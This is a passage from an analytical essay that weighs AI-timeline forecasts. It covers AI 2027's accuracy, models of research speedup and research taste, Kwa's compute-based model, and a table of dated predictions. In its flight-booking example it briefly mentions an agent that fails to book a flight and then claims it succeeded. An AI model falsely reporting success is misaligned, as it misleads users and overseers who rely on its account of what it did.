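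Some of the scenario's other predictions were more accurate, and others were less so. The forecasters consider its account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. They estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story. But China does not appear to have merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had it doing by mid-2026. Leading AI companies' defenses against their own agents also fall short of the scenario's security standard. The biggest numerical error was in predicting American public attention to AI, which has no direct bearing on how fast the technology improves.

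### From faster coding to faster research

An automated coder would not automate research by itself. In a July note about Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much more research people get done when they can produce more code:

research uplift = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is how many times more code researchers produce, and *β* is the share of their time they spend coding. If they produce eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, their research speeds up by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

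Amdahl's law gives a lower answer. Even with unlimited code, a researcher who codes half the time could work at most twice as fast. METR's formula gives a higher answer because it assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. In Demirer and colleagues' data on software projects, extra code was a very poor substitute for later human effort, which favours a formula closer to Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Project also assumes that one kind of coding work can replace another only to a small degree.

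The rest of the speedup in the group's model has to come from better "research taste", the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. Once AI does all the research, improvements in taste make it better at improving itself. Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly taste improves as models become more capable and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

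The group summarizes the balance between them as *b*, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 0.7, roughly the value in *AI 2027*, ten doublings take about 19 months and make research about a thousand times as fast. If *b* is 1.2, ten doublings take 13 years.

In December, Lifland's median settings gave a *b* of 1.2, so the loop did not sustain itself through better research judgement alone. In 38% of his simulations *b* was below 1, and in 17% it was at least as favourable as in *AI 2027*. Takeoff can be fast even when *b* is above 1, because the model also includes growing supplies of computing power. After allowing for things the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the automated coder. Still, one of the forecasters' own models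 suggests that the explosion at the centre of their scenario probably won't happen through better research judgement alone, and Naam is more doubtful than they are.

This part of the forecast depends most on how fast research taste improves. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of that speed with Lifland's lower one lengthened the forecast time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland raised his estimate slightly in August because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, the evaluation's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 5 has research taste on a par with that of human experts.

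That seems to contradict the shadow evaluations, in which agents showed very poor judgement. But P-Zero Research tested taste on verifiable tasks, and the shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 might be much better than those models, or taste may be another skill that looks far stronger when a program can check the answer. Repeating the shadow evaluations with newer models would help settle this.

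### A simpler model, and what experts said

Kwa's alternative model has eight settings instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that people remain the bottleneck on any task agents can't do and that agents never fully automate AI research, and it gives research taste no special treatment. Even with these deliberately cautious assumptions, his median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032.

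The central quantity is the share of research tasks that agents can do, which Kwa puts at 25–50% in January 2026. He assumes that this share follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows, where effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. By his estimate, going from 50% to 73% takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% requires multiplying effective compute by that factor about 4.6 times.

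Computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, getting from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 to 7.5 years. This rough calculation leaves out the speedup from automation and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029, but it shows why his answer falls in the early 2030s.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim is too strong. He describes his settings as educated guesses and says the work took about 15 hours. More importantly, the logistic curve assumes that more computing power will automate the last few per cent of research tasks as smoothly as it did the earlier ones. Someone who thinks choosing research questions is a different kind of problem would reject that assumption, and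 the model contains no evidence for it. Kwa also thinks the model probably can't be tested on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

Expert surveys don't settle the matter either. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These outcomes are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that most respondents hadn't thought carefully about the dates. The survey also predates useful coding agents. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of forecasting markets and platforms gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

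### Predictions with dates

The two sides' joint essay in Asterisk contains several predictions that time will test. The table lists these with others from AI companies and forecasters:

| Prediction | Who made it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the leading 2025 models' reports by 2027 or 2028 | Both sides | On course, with SWE-bench Verified at about 97% |
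| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Both sides | Open |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Both sides | Open |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work autonomously for long periods | Both sides | Already wrong for some kinds of task |
| Median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, November 2025 | Open, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved related forecasts earlier |
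| Automated coder by mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Open |
| An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI, as a goal | Open |
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic | Open, with little time left |
| People will still outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | Narayanan and Kapoor | Untestable for now |

The first four predictions don't separate the two sides, since both made them. The flight-booking prediction is weak because nobody involved would be very surprised by either result. They used "unreliable" to mean failing in ways a human travel agent wouldn't. A human might book an inconvenient flight, but wouldn't get distracted by the website, fail to book anything and then claim to have succeeded.

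The forecasters agreed only "barely" that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shifted their median dates about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If Kokotajlo's 2030 median for strong AGI shifted by the same amount, he might no longer agree.

Anthropic's prediction is the boldest, and others who expect rapid progress have doubted it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives it about a 6% chance, using a definition its author wrote to make the prediction testable. If powerful AI does not appear by early 2027, that will count against Anthropic's prediction but hardly at all against later forecasts.

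Another of Kokotajlo's predictions has mostly come true. In December 2025, he worried that METR would have all but given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because creating longer tasks and timing people on them costs much more. Five months later, METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable, though it has since added longer tasks. His forecast is becoming harder to test because the trend he expects to speed up is becoming difficult to observe.

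The forecasts have also become harder to test because, since August, the group has made them conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes sense if the aim is to inform decisions about whether to slow down. But if a government or company deliberately delayed the automated coder, its late arrival wouldn't count against the forecast, so anyone testing the forecast will also have to judge whether development went as fast as it could have.

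### Observations that would separate the two sides

In July 2025, researchers including Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, but found none. In the joint essay that followed, both teams said they were working together on metrics to show which future was coming. No post on the AI Futures Project's blog between January and late November 2026 appears to announce these metrics. The closest thing is a January invitation for readers to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion.

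Narayanan and Kapoor, however, write that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view has "failed and/or is no longer useful". The forecasters have no equally clear test, because they give a range of dates. Halstead's probabilities leave a 40% chance that no automated coder exists by January 2030. Someone who holds the normal-technology view might put that chance at 95%. If none exists by then, the result would favour the normal-technology view by a factor of only 2.4. An automated coder in 2028 would favour the forecasters far more strongly.

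Researchers already collect the kinds of evidence that could provide earlier signs. Both sides expect AI to accelerate research somewhat before it can do all of it, so a modest speedup in AI progress would not distinguish between them. An acceleration that kept getting stronger for several years would be much more informative, particularly if spending and staff weren't growing as fast. Agents passing shadow evaluations would also be informative, because it would show improvement in the judgement that automatically scored tests don't measure. If agents began to pass before coding was fully automated, that would undermine the claim that judgement is the slowest part of research to improve.

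Costs should include the time people spend checking the work, and counts of merged code should exclude changes that were accepted only because nobody had time to read them.

| Observation | What the trend forecasters expect | What Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound code merged without human correction or checking | Nearly all code at the leading AI company, around 2028 to 2030 | Common for small, clearly described changes, while engineers remain necessary for the rest | Inferred for both, from the forecasters' milestone and from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that mastering SWE-bench won't replace engineers |
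| Reliability compared with accuracy | Flaws like the flight-booking failure disappear plausibly by 2030 and probably by 2035 | This takes much longer | Stated by both |
| Shadow evaluations passed | Regularly, around or soon after the automation of coding | Rarely, until agents' judgement improves, which more computing power alone won't ensure | Inferred for both |
| Sustained acceleration of AI progress | Moderate at first, then dramatic once AI does all the research | Limited, because new bottlenecks replace old ones | Stated by both |
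| Cost per finished task, including checking | Falls fast enough for companies to run very large numbers of agents with little oversight | Running costs fall quickly, but checking costs fall slowly | Inferred for both, except that Narayanan has said he expects running costs to fall |
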